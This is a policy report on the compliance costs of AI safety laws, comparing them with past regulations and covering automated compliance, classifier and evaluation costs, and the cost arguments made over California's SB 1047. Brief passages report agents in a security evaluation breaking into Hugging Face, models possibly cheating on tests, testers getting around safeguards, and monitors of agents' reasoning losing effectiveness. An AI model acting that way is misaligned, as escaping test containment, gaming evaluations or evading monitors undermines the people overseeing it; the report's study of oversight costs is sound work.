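The centre brake light in a car's rear window cost about twice what the US road safety agency had forecast. Harrington and colleagues mention the rule but leave it out of their main count because it concerns neither the environment nor the workplace. The lights still seem to have been worth the cost. In an evaluation published in 1998, the agency estimated that they cost about $206 million a year and prevented $655 million in property damage, although they prevented a much smaller share of crashes than early trials had suggested.

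The vehicle exhaust inspection programme cost only slightly more per vehicle than forecast, but the repairs cut pollution far less than expected. If each vehicle costs 10% more and yields half the reduction, each ton of pollution removed costs 2.2 times the forecast. That explains how Harrington and colleagues can describe the same rule as slightly over its forecast in one place and substantially over in another.

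A substitute can also be worse than regulators expect. In 1988, the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost a total of $135 million. It correctly predicted what farmers would use instead but overestimated how well the substitute would work. A virus then spread through potato fields and may have destroyed more than $100 million of the crop, although potatoes accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use. The EPA later allowed farmers in some places to use aldicarb again.

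### Why costs exceeded the forecasts

In several cases, it was unclear exactly what a rule required when forecasters estimated its cost. The SEC published its cost estimate before auditors had a standard for checking controls. Harrington and colleagues also cite a review of five hazardous waste rules. The cost estimates for three of them left out items such as old batteries and fluorescent lamps. The EPA was unsure whether the rules covered these items. The rules did cover them, and a later exemption saved an estimated $200 million.

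A vague duty gets more expensive when doing too little is riskier than doing too much. Hospitals spent slightly more than forecast to limit ethylene oxide, mainly because managers feared long-term harm to staff and future lawsuits. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, executives must personally certify the company's accounts and face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify false ones. They therefore gain from extra checks that shareholders pay for.

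Auditors have similar incentives. They can lose their reputation or be sued if they test too little, and they can charge for the extra hours if they test too much. In 2003 the SEC expected companies' costs to stay low because companies could design their own controls. But that freedom is worth little if an auditor decides which controls are good enough, and the auditor may never have seen the cheaper option. The 2007 reforms worked partly because they allowed auditors to do less.

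Rules that tighten after the forecast add costs it did not include, especially if they apply to work already under way. Once construction has begun, a change that would have required only a revised drawing can mean breaking up concrete. Nuclear plants were unusually exposed to such changes because they took years to build.

These explanations come from cases chosen because they went over budget, so they can't show how often vague duties or outside auditors lead to overruns. The brake light requirement was simple and precise, yet its cost doubled. The cost of a duty to test and report can also stay close to forecast. Ontario's programme for monitoring industrial waste water cost 50.9 million Canadian dollars against a forecast of 43.6 million, within the 20% margin the province had allowed. The province specified what companies had to monitor, which probably helped. But the forecasts for individual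 industries were far off, and electric power companies paid almost twice as much as expected.

### How AI safety duties compare

Section 404 is the closest precedent for the audits of frontier developers that Illinois will require. Under both laws, the company writes its own procedures, assesses itself and publishes a conclusion, and an independent firm checks the work. Neither law sets a required level of safety. Section 404 lets a company keep weak controls if it discloses them, but many companies spent heavily to avoid having to disclose any because they expected investors to react badly. A frontier developer that must publish a summary of its audit will have a similar reason to satisfy the auditor.

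The audit is also the part of the AI laws that forecasters know least about. If the first AI auditors test everything they can think of, as accountants did in 2004, the first audits could cost several times as much as later ones. Accountants could improve quickly because thousands of companies needed the same service, and the PCAOB could rewrite the standard for every accountant at once. AI auditors will have only a handful of clients, and their costs may fall more slowly if nobody has similar authority over them.

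Paperwork would not be a heavy burden on the biggest developers even if its cost were underestimated by a factor of 48, the headline error for Section 404. The highest first-year estimate for New York's RAISE Act, as originally drafted, was about $1.4 million. Multiplying that by 48 gives $67 million, or about 0.6% of what Anthropic spends in a year on training, research and internal use. For a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, it would be 13% of revenue.

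The penalties in the three state laws create less pressure to over-comply than those in Sarbanes-Oxley. The fines are small for companies this size, and executives don't have to certify the safety framework under threat of prison. But a lawsuit after an accident could cost far more than the fines, and that alone might lead a developer to keep extra records and run extra tests.

The bigger risk for frontier developers is that the rules will tighten, since New York and California may both still demand more paperwork. A requirement that starts with a developer's next model is like a change to a building's plans, while one that applies to a model halfway through training or already in use by customers is closer to what happened to the nuclear plants. Even then, rerunning a test costs a developer far less than replacing a wall costs a builder.

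The GDPR is a better guide to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Both laws cover firms of every size, use broad terms such as "appropriate" measures and set fines as a share of worldwide turnover. Small firms have less legal help to interpret those terms. If the pattern repeats, the largest losses will come from hiring tools and credit models that small firms withdraw or never launch, rather than from the hours of documentation counted in the Commission's 2021 study. Some of those lost products will be ones the law was meant to stop.

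## Whether AI safety compliance is getting cheaper

Unlike steel mills and listed companies, AI developers may soon use their own products to do much of their compliance work. If they do, costs could fall without any change in the law, and forecasts based on the hours compliance takes today would be too high. Researchers have also found that some technical costs of safety have risen while others have fallen.

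### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier, legal scholars who say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, call this prospect "automated compliance" (*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

Most of the work that frontier AI laws require is done at a computer. An AI agent could run safety tests on a new model, compile the results into a public report, watch for incidents and draft the notice to the regulator. It could also attack the model to look for weaknesses, follow changes in the law and update internal procedures to match.

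Some compliance will stay expensive. Guarding a data centre takes people on site, and if a rule requires human testers, the developer has to hire them. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), software can't shorten the wait.

Earlier estimates can be used to gauge how much automation could save. In the European Commission's 2021 study, staff spend 343 hours on a high-risk system, at a cost of about €11,000 out of a total of €29,277. If AI did all of that work for free, apart from the 27 hours of human oversight, the total would fall by about a third, or by more if AI also replaced some of the consultants. For a frontier developer, paperwork under the first version of New York's RAISE Act was estimated to cost $1.4 million at most, compared with Scott Alexander's estimate of $25 million for testing. Automating the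 paperwork would cut the combined cost by about 5% at most.

Legal scholar Paul Ohm expects AI to push compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect higher costs to remain, and claim only that AI will reduce costs in some cases. They don't measure the savings. They cite reports from compliance staff who have benefited from AI tools and the fact that many companies sell such tools, though they treat the companies' advertising with caution.

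AI labour also costs money, so it could make compliance much cheaper but not close to free. Inc. Russia reports figures from a letter to the British prime minister by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day. At public prices, those agents cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, so a day of AI work costs roughly a third as much as a day of human work.

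### Waiting for the tools before a rule starts

A rule that takes effect before automated compliance tools exist still imposes its full cost. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of a bill that fines anyone who exports certain models without authorisation. The bill covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and would make it much easier for a beginner to engineer a pathogen. Deciding whether a model meets that description now takes human experts, whom a small developer may be unable to afford. Under the paper's sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can decide the question. The system must cost no more than $10,000 per model, be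 wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, and be available to every covered firm on fair terms.

Computing and revenue thresholds exempt small firms from compliance costs that larger firms still pay. They also limit those costs relative to the price of training. If one evaluation cost $10,000, that would be 0.1% of the price of the cheapest training run the bill covers.

The 1% limit may be impossible to verify. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch them all. Few laboratories, if any, could assemble 300 such models, and variants of a single model would be too alike for a fair test. False alarms are a problem too. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a system that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about as many false alarms as correct warnings.

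O'Keefe and Frazier concede that the tool's savings would be hard to measure, and that the law would start too late if the danger arrived before the tool. They expect the trigger to encourage companies to build the tool, because the law guarantees it a market. That is plausible for an outside supplier. But a developer that the law would cover has a reason not to build the tool, since the law cannot start until somebody does, and frontier developers are probably the companies best able to build it.

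### Whether regulators can trust the results

Marino and Lane argue that an automated checker needs every fact that bears on compliance, kept up to date, and a way to verify facts that come from outsiders. If something is missing, the checker may pass a system that breaks the law. Researchers do not yet know how to verify an outside supplier's claims, for example about training data, without direct access to the data. This is a bigger obstacle for high-risk systems, which firms often assemble from other companies' parts, than for a frontier developer that trains its own model.

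Companies may also learn to pass the automated check without serving the law's purpose. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised this objection with O'Keefe and Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). Frazier answered that companies would have little reason to change their behaviour, because passing an automated check would earn them no reward. But the paper proposes rewarding firms that properly use an approved tool, perhaps with fewer inspections or a legal presumption that they had complied. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to firms that mislead the tool, so someone would still have to identify those firms.

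Human checking reduces the time AI saves. If a report used to take 100 hours, and AI now drafts it in minutes but a lawyer spends 20 hours checking it, the company saves about 80 hours. Skipping the check is risky because the company is still responsible for mistakes. AISI warns of a similar problem in research in its letter. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and errors that those systems miss can affect later models.

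### More reports and the same wait

When reports become cheap, regulators may ask for more of them. Frazier said on the podcast that if compliance costs almost nothing, there is little reason not to regulate everyone. If five developers each spend $1.4 million on paperwork, the total is $7 million. If AI then cuts the cost to $1,000 per firm and lawmakers extend the duty to 50,000 firms, the total rises to $50 million.

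O'Keefe and Frazier expect automation to let regulators request exactly the information they need instead of broad disclosures. But an example in their own paper gives reason for doubt, since it shows that reporting duties can grow even when each report is expensive. Federal agencies in the United States must assess the environmental impact of major projects, and the average assessment took 1,675 days by the time Congress's auditor studied them in 2014.

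Automation also doesn't shorten waiting periods set by law. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would last 60 to 90 days whether people or AI did the paperwork. O'Keefe suggests that with AI's help, three months of study might provide as much safety as six do now, but lawmakers would have to shorten the period in the law.

AI could shorten the delay when a release is waiting for people to finish a task. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, repair broken infrastructure and check runs in which the model may have cheated, and AI could do some of this work.

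### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic has reported a drop in the cost of its classifiers, smaller AI systems that read conversations with a model and block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The first version raised the computing cost of running a model by 23.7%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 2026 version adds about 1%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

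*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of each design relative to the first. The table's last column multiplies those figures by 23.7%.

| Design | Cost relative to the first version | Approximate addition to the cost of running a model |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 100% | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150% | 36% |
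| Cheap classifier for everything, full classifier for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 6.6% |
| Probe for everything, full classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Better protection made the system more expensive at first. An updated version of the full classifier, running on more efficient software, then cut the cost to about a third. Most of the remaining saving came from screening. In the third design, a classifier about a third as expensive as the full one checked every conversation and sent about 10% on to the full one, for a total of about 43% of the cost of using the full classifier on everything. The final design replaces the cheaper classifier with a probe, a simple formula that adds almost no cost because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier, which brings the total down to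 about 5.5%, an eighth of the third design's cost.

Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the final design than in the first, so the saving did not come from weaker protection. Anthropic reports that the new system also refuses fewer harmless requests, 0.05% compared with 0.38% for the original. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design, their copy refused only 0.073%, so the new design itself accounts for little of the drop.

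Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.0. The full classifier costs about the same to run on any model, so the percentage would be higher for a cheaper one. Anthropic spent at most about $3 billion on computing for customers in the first half of 2026, equivalent to $6 billion a year. If classifiers guarded all of that computing, a 23.7% overhead would cost $1.4 billion a year and a 1% overhead would cost $60 million. Even $60 million is more than twice Alexander's testing budget, which does not cover running safeguards.

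Commercial need explains this reduction better than any law. Cunningham and colleagues write that the overhead of about 23% had made the first system less practical to deploy. They were testing its replacement on live traffic in December 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. A company that adds almost a quarter to its running costs risks losing customers to rivals that don't. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers matched the performance of a classifier with a 25% overhead by adding only as much computing as one of a model's many layers uses, though they warned that attackers who adapted to their method might defeat it.

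The reduction still lowers the cost of complying with later laws. Anthropic published the method, so a developer that adds classifiers to meet the EU's duty to reduce risks can start from the cheap design. But a probe needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a start-up whose product runs on another company's closed model can't build one and has to rely on the supplier.

### The computing cost of tests

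Testing the best models, however, has become more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined test results with model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year, although the programming figure rests on few models. The researchers attribute most of the fall to better software, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But over the same period, running the best model on these tests became three to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length.

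Frontier laws mostly concern new models, so the rising cost of testing matters more for compliance. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it reveals soon become cheap for everyone. If a developer waited for testing to get cheaper, the public could already buy access to any dangerous abilities by the time the developer tested for them.

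Smaller tests would save money but miss some abilities. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers gave agents different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

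AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or slightly more slowly. A 40-hour task would therefore need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If a one-hour task takes 5 million tokens at $1 per million, running 100 such tasks six times each costs $3,000, and doing the same with 40-hour tasks costs $40,000 to $120,000. AISI also says, more roughly, that a week's work takes billions of tokens, which would put the cost of the 40-hour tasks at $600,000 or more.

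These sums are small for a frontier developer but may not stay that way. Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year. Testing costs will shrink as a share of that bill if they grow threefold a year, but will soon be a significant expense if they grow 18-fold.

Outside evaluators feel the cost much sooner. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article connected with the EvalEval Coalition's project for sharing test results, reports that researchers spent about $40,000 testing nine models once on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Repeating the tests eight times to see how consistent the models are would cost about $320,000. One run of a benchmark in which an agent replicates 20 research papers costs about $9,500, nearly all of the $10,000 that O'Keefe and Frazier's clause would allow for a complete assessment of biological risk.

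Researchers have had limited success in making agent tests cheaper. For tests of separate questions, a well-chosen sample can cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, which work through each task in many steps, choosing tasks of medium difficulty saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines this kind of selection on eight benchmarks. One pass through a programming benchmark can cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, so *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a method that stops a run once its outcome looks predictable.

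Selecting tasks of medium difficulty and stopping runs early both aim to preserve the ranking of models, but a safety test has to find the most dangerous thing one model can do. The first method removes the hardest tasks, and the second may cut off the long runs in which AISI's agents eventually succeeded. Developers could save money more safely by sharing results. Laboratories, auditors and universities often pay separately for the same tests, and the EvalEval article estimates that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the shortcuts combined. An Illinois auditor could save money this way by accepting a developer's test records, but the audit would then depend on the developer's own work.

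### The hours of expert work

Longer tasks also require more human labour. To find out how hard a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it. One of its sets of research tasks took 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. The same number of attempts at 40-hour tasks would take up to 2,840 hours. At $100 an hour, the maximum cost would rise from about $57,000 to $284,000.

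Evaluators already need longer tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in the set AISI uses to track progress in cybersecurity takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the newest models begin to fail. An evaluator can spread the cost of new tasks over every developer it tests, but only a few companies train such models, and each new set of tasks quickly becomes too easy for them.

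Stronger safeguards also take longer to test. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which would cost about $260,000 at $150 an hour. For a large developer, that is trivial compared with the saving in computing. A small developer would need to hire the same testers for nearly as long.

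### Harder oversight

Developers often use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests before the release of new models, many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI, where they work, had warned of such a decline in May in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, according to its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

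Nobody has published an estimate of what this will cost. Monitors are cheap because they read text that the agent produces anyway. If that text becomes less informative, developers will have to use more human reviewers, run more tests or give agents less freedom. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor refers one in 1,000 to a person, who spends a minute on each. The company needs two people to do this. If a less reliable monitor has to refer one in 100, the company needs 21. Part of that expense would not be a compliance cost, since a developer needs to control its own agents whether or not a law requires it.

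Testing now needs stronger precautions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports troubling behaviour in tests of other companies' models. Evaluators will have to isolate agents from outside networks more thoroughly, watch them more closely and be ready to stop a run. They also have to keep tests realistic, because an agent with no access to anything may not show everything it can do.

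AISI disclosed in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it had an incident during its own testing, so developers are not the only ones who face the expense of secure testing. Secure test facilities are mostly a fixed cost. A frontier developer needs them for its own research and can spread the cost over many models, while an independent auditor starting work in Illinois in 2028 may have only two or three clients to pay for them.

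## How cost claims and historical comparisons are used in the debate

People use cost claims to attack and defend AI safety laws, although nobody has measured what such a law costs. American law sometimes requires an official cost estimate, and a court can strike down a rule if the estimate is poor. More often, a cost figure matters only because it persuades a legislator or a governor.

### Where the law requires an estimate

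Federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their largest rules. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks the analysis, and agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during its review. Opponents then challenge almost every major rule in court, and about 30% of challenged rules fail. Courts decide most of these cases on procedure or the limits of the agency's powers, but they can also reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency cannot explain the choices in its analysis. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an SEC rule on how shareholders nominate directors because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects.

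An agency may leave out numbers it cannot estimate. One agency, defending a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, explained that the benefits were too hard to quantify. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who used to run OIRA, has suggested that even a $600 million rule against financial crises could survive in court on that basis. The benefits of a frontier AI rule would be equally hard to quantify, so the cost estimate might be the only large number in the record and the easiest one for a developer's lawyers to attack.

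This review covers only rules that federal agencies write. Congress and state legislatures can pass a law without estimating what it will cost companies, as California, New York and Illinois did. A federal licensing scheme like the one in the FRONTIER Act would probably need a full analysis, because an agency would have to write the detailed rules. Anthropic's draft bill gives agencies almost no power to write rules, so it would mostly avoid such an analysis.

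California agencies must prepare a detailed economic analysis of any regulation with an impact above $50 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The estimate for the state's privacy rules came from such an analysis, but SB 53 didn't need one because it is a statute.

Legislatures do ask what a bill will cost the state. For SB 53, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year, mostly on eight staff. Planning a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. The committee did not estimate developers' costs. The version it examined required audits from 2030, a requirement the final law dropped.

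The same kind of review produced a far larger figure for AB 1018, California's bill on automated decisions. Compliance could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. Agencies and public hospitals use the systems that AB 1018 would regulate, but no state agency trains frontier models. A fiscal note includes compliance costs only where the government itself must comply, so comparing the two notes would greatly exaggerate the difference in cost between the bills.

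Advocates of federal preemption, under which Congress would override state AI laws, also cite cost. In *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, the economist Sebastien Laye calls differing state rules "a tax on experimentation". Laye cites roughly 100 state laws in 2025 but does not estimate their cost. The main examples are Colorado's law on discrimination and state limits on AI in mental health care. Laye would have Congress require developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report incidents promptly, which is close to what SB 53 already requires. Laye is therefore arguing much more against broad state rules than against the content of frontier rules.

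OpenAI argued in 2024 that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, disagreed. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* reports his reply that California would never have passed its privacy law if it had waited for Congress. A cost estimate could also matter in court, because a company can challenge a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

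### The figures used against SB 1047

SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and models made by spending more than $10 million to adapt one of these. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), it required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut down models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 has no audit requirement or general duty of care.

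The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led the business opposition, took its figures from Encina Advisors, a consultancy that had also estimated job losses from bills the chamber labels "job killers" (CalChamber, *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*). Encina's *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (August 12, 2024) concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state, mainly because of uncertainty about liability. Encina wrote that the potential loss was difficult to quantify, and it did not estimate compliance costs.

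Encina listed sums that show how much California gains from technology. One was the $1.86 billion in state income tax that workers in physical, engineering and life sciences research and development paid in 2023. That sector had 111,259 employees at about 3,500 establishments. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the establishments had nothing to do with frontier AI. California would lose the whole $1.86 billion only if every one of those employees left or lost their job.

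Nine days later, CalChamber published *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). The article presented the $1.86 billion, along with $17.6 billion in capital gains taxes, as a glimpse of the "potential fallout", but left out Encina's admission that the loss was hard to quantify. It also repeated Encina's mistake of describing a rise in capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%. The mistake was probably careless rather than deliberate, since it weakened the chamber's own case.

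Amendments to the bill announced on August 15 limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and dropped a proposed new regulator over concerns about institutional overhead, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors. Encina's forecast of an exodus was based on the bill's liability, but the chamber repeated it six days after the amendments without mentioning that they had narrowed that liability.

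In a veto request of September 6, CalChamber (2024) and a dozen other groups warned, without citing a source, that the state risked "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue. That is between 1% and 5% of the earlier sum of $1.86 billion. The letter also predicted high compliance costs but gave no figure.

Other opponents gave no figure for compliance costs either. A letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called compliance "expensive and time-consuming", and a joint letter from NetChoice and seven other groups (2024) called the costs burdensome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to Newsom on SB 1047 (2024) quoted an estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, but did not estimate how much of that the bill would prevent.

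Supporters were no more precise about costs. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2024) called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. An actual estimate might have helped the opponents, since Scott Alexander's later figure of $25 million for testing would have been a quarter of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered, before subtracting the cost of tests that developers already ran.

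Much of the exaggeration concerned who would have to comply. Brookings lists claims that the bill applied directly to start-ups and academics, and says that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz misread the rules on adapted models. If a bill covers five developers and legislators believe it covers 5,000 firms, they will overestimate the total cost by a factor of 1,000 even if they have the right cost per firm. The chamber made a better argument, that costs would be passed on to businesses that build on the largest models, but it did not estimate those costs.

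Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, without citing a compliance cost. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* also quotes his worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public.

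Companies' threats to leave may have mattered more than any cost figure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state (Michigan Public, 2024). *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reports that technology companies again threatened to leave in 2025 if politicians did not back down, and that activists thought the tactic had worked. Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work, that year, PYMNTS reports.

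Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) estimated that SB 7 would create at least $523.7 million a year in extra work for personnel departments. Encina could calculate this because it could count the employees who might appeal a decision or ask for their data, with about 10.7 million in the data group. The estimate depends on the rate of appeals and requests, which Encina had to assume because there was no experience to draw on.

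### The "cry wolf" argument

Supporters of regulation often argue that industries have usually exaggerated the cost of rules they opposed, and that AI companies have the same motive. They conclude that people should discount what AI companies say about costs.

A 2004 report by Public Citizen gives the fullest statement of the first premise. It claims that actual costs have never reached the level industry predicted. The Cry Wolf Project, which campaigns against such predictions, hosts the report. A Pew Charitable Trusts fact sheet makes a similar claim, with five examples.

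Pew's five examples are all successes, and some of its evidence is second-hand. It cites the Public Citizen report for the general pattern and Hodges's paper for part of its account of CFCs. It gives no cost figures for seat belts. For air bags, Pew contrasts carmakers' estimate of $800 a vehicle with a true cost of about $300. But the two sources it cites date from 1981 and January 1984, and Pew dates the requirement to 1984, so the $300 was probably another forecast.

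Pew's figures for acid rain have the same problem. The power industry predicted that the programme would cost $5.5 billion a year at first and $7.1 billion by 2000, and Pew compares this with a White House figure of $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion. That range almost matches the revised forecasts for 2010, so it is probably not a measured cost either. The industry's prediction still looks several times too high, since the total cost in 1995 was below $1 billion.

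Advocates on both sides quote cost figures without their conditions. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours regulation, complains that members of Congress quote industry figures without the researchers' caveats. In its own summary of the acid rain case, the Center applies the $5.5 billion prediction to the whole period from 1990 to 2000, while Pew describes it as the initial cost.

People who make this argument also tend to group industry's predictions with official ones, which have a more mixed record. Public Citizen reasonably argues that the two overlap because agencies often get their data from the companies they are about to regulate. Those companies may insist on confidentiality, which prevents outsiders from checking the data. When OSHA estimated what a formaldehyde limit would cost about 4,000 foundries, it started from a study done for an industry institute with no foundry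 members, and added visits to two foundries. OSHA later corrected several assumptions after a car workers' union and others sent evidence.

In 1977 an industry group estimated the cost of an OSHA policy on cancer-causing chemicals by studying seven of them, which it had picked to show the greatest burden. Under cross-examination it admitted that other choices could have given different results. An agency estimating the cost of AI tests would also depend on the industry's choice of data, because developers hold nearly all of it.

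Many AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate compliance costs, but that does not show that a particular figure is wrong or how far to reduce it. Past cost forecasts have been both too high and too low, and the errors vary too much for a standard discount to work. There are also few industry estimates to discount. The companies and trade groups that fought SB 1047 mostly predicted harm without estimating compliance costs, and the best-known figures for AI rules come from consultants, think tanks and a blogger.

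In the AI debate, researchers have used the history mainly to answer a different objection, that the risks are unproven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It quotes, without attribution, a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress writing about SB 1047 in 2024, and asks readers to guess the speakers.

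The quotations sound alike, but the doctor was wrong because of the evidence on smoking, which has no bearing on AI. Casper and colleagues also report that a widely cited article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. These ties are a good reason to check the article's arguments, but they do not refute them.

### The opponents' history

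Opponents also argue from history, saying that early rules on a new technology cost far more than lawmakers expected, mostly because of products that were never built. AI rules resemble these early rules, they argue, so low cost estimates for AI rules are probably wrong. Their usual examples are the GDPR, drug approval and Britain's early laws on motor vehicles.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead. Parliament repealed the flag requirement in 1896 and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour. Some writers blame the Act for Britain's loss of its early lead in making cars.

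Parliament wrote the Act for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons. Petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the Act could have held back a car industry for about ten years, not thirty. But it applied the same limits to a one-ton car as to a steam engine, so it is a fair example of the risk of fixed thresholds. Carriage makers and railways had also lobbied for strict limits on their new competitors.

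A list of early safety laws that included American steamboats would support the opposite conclusion. In 1838 Congress required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and deadly explosions continued. Stricter laws improved on this vague one by setting detailed standards in 1852 and creating a national inspection service in 1871.

Drug approval is a stronger example of lost products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the number was already falling before the law. The comparison fits a licensing scheme for AI, but not the three state laws.

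The GDPR is a fair comparison for the broader AI rules but a poor one for SB 53. Laye cites studies linking the GDPR to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets, and the app study does support the claim about fewer new apps.

Opponents choose historical comparisons as selectively as supporters do, and they seldom compare a forecast with a result. Nobody seems to have forecast the cost of the red flag law, so it cannot show that lawmakers underestimate costs. Laye's op-ed does not mention a better example for its argument, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which cost several times what the SEC forecast. Opponents also dismiss a low estimate because a large developer endorses it, but the developer's motive does not prove the estimate wrong.

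### Which conditions AI rules share

A past rule is a useful guide to an AI rule only if the conditions that raised or lowered its cost also apply to the AI rule. The table lists the main conditions from past rules that cost more or less than forecast.

| Condition in past cases | Effect on cost | Present in frontier rules? | Present in rules on AI in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper method was nearly ready | Fell | Partly: AI can draft reports, but testing the best models is getting dearer | Partly: AI can do much of the paperwork |
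| Firms could choose their method | Fell | Yes, unless auditors accept only familiar tests | Partly: the law lists the duties but leaves detail to firms |
| Firms could trade permits | Fell | No | No |
| The rule set a measurable limit | Fell | No | Mostly no |
| Many firms repeated the same task | Fell | No | Yes |
| Forecasters did not know exactly what the rule required | Rose | Partly: California and New York may add detail | Yes |
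| Doing too little was riskier than doing too much | Rose | Weakly: fines are small, though lawsuits may not be | Yes: EU fines reach 3% of turnover |
| The rule tightened after the forecast | Rose | Likely | Not so far: the EU has postponed and narrowed its rules |

The acid rain programme, the supporters' favourite example, resembles frontier AI rules only in letting companies choose how to comply. Supporters who expect savings on that scale need another reason to expect them, such as automation. Opponents who expect cost overruns like those under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can point to the audit requirement in Illinois, but the penalties under frontier rules are much weaker than those under Sarbanes-Oxley.

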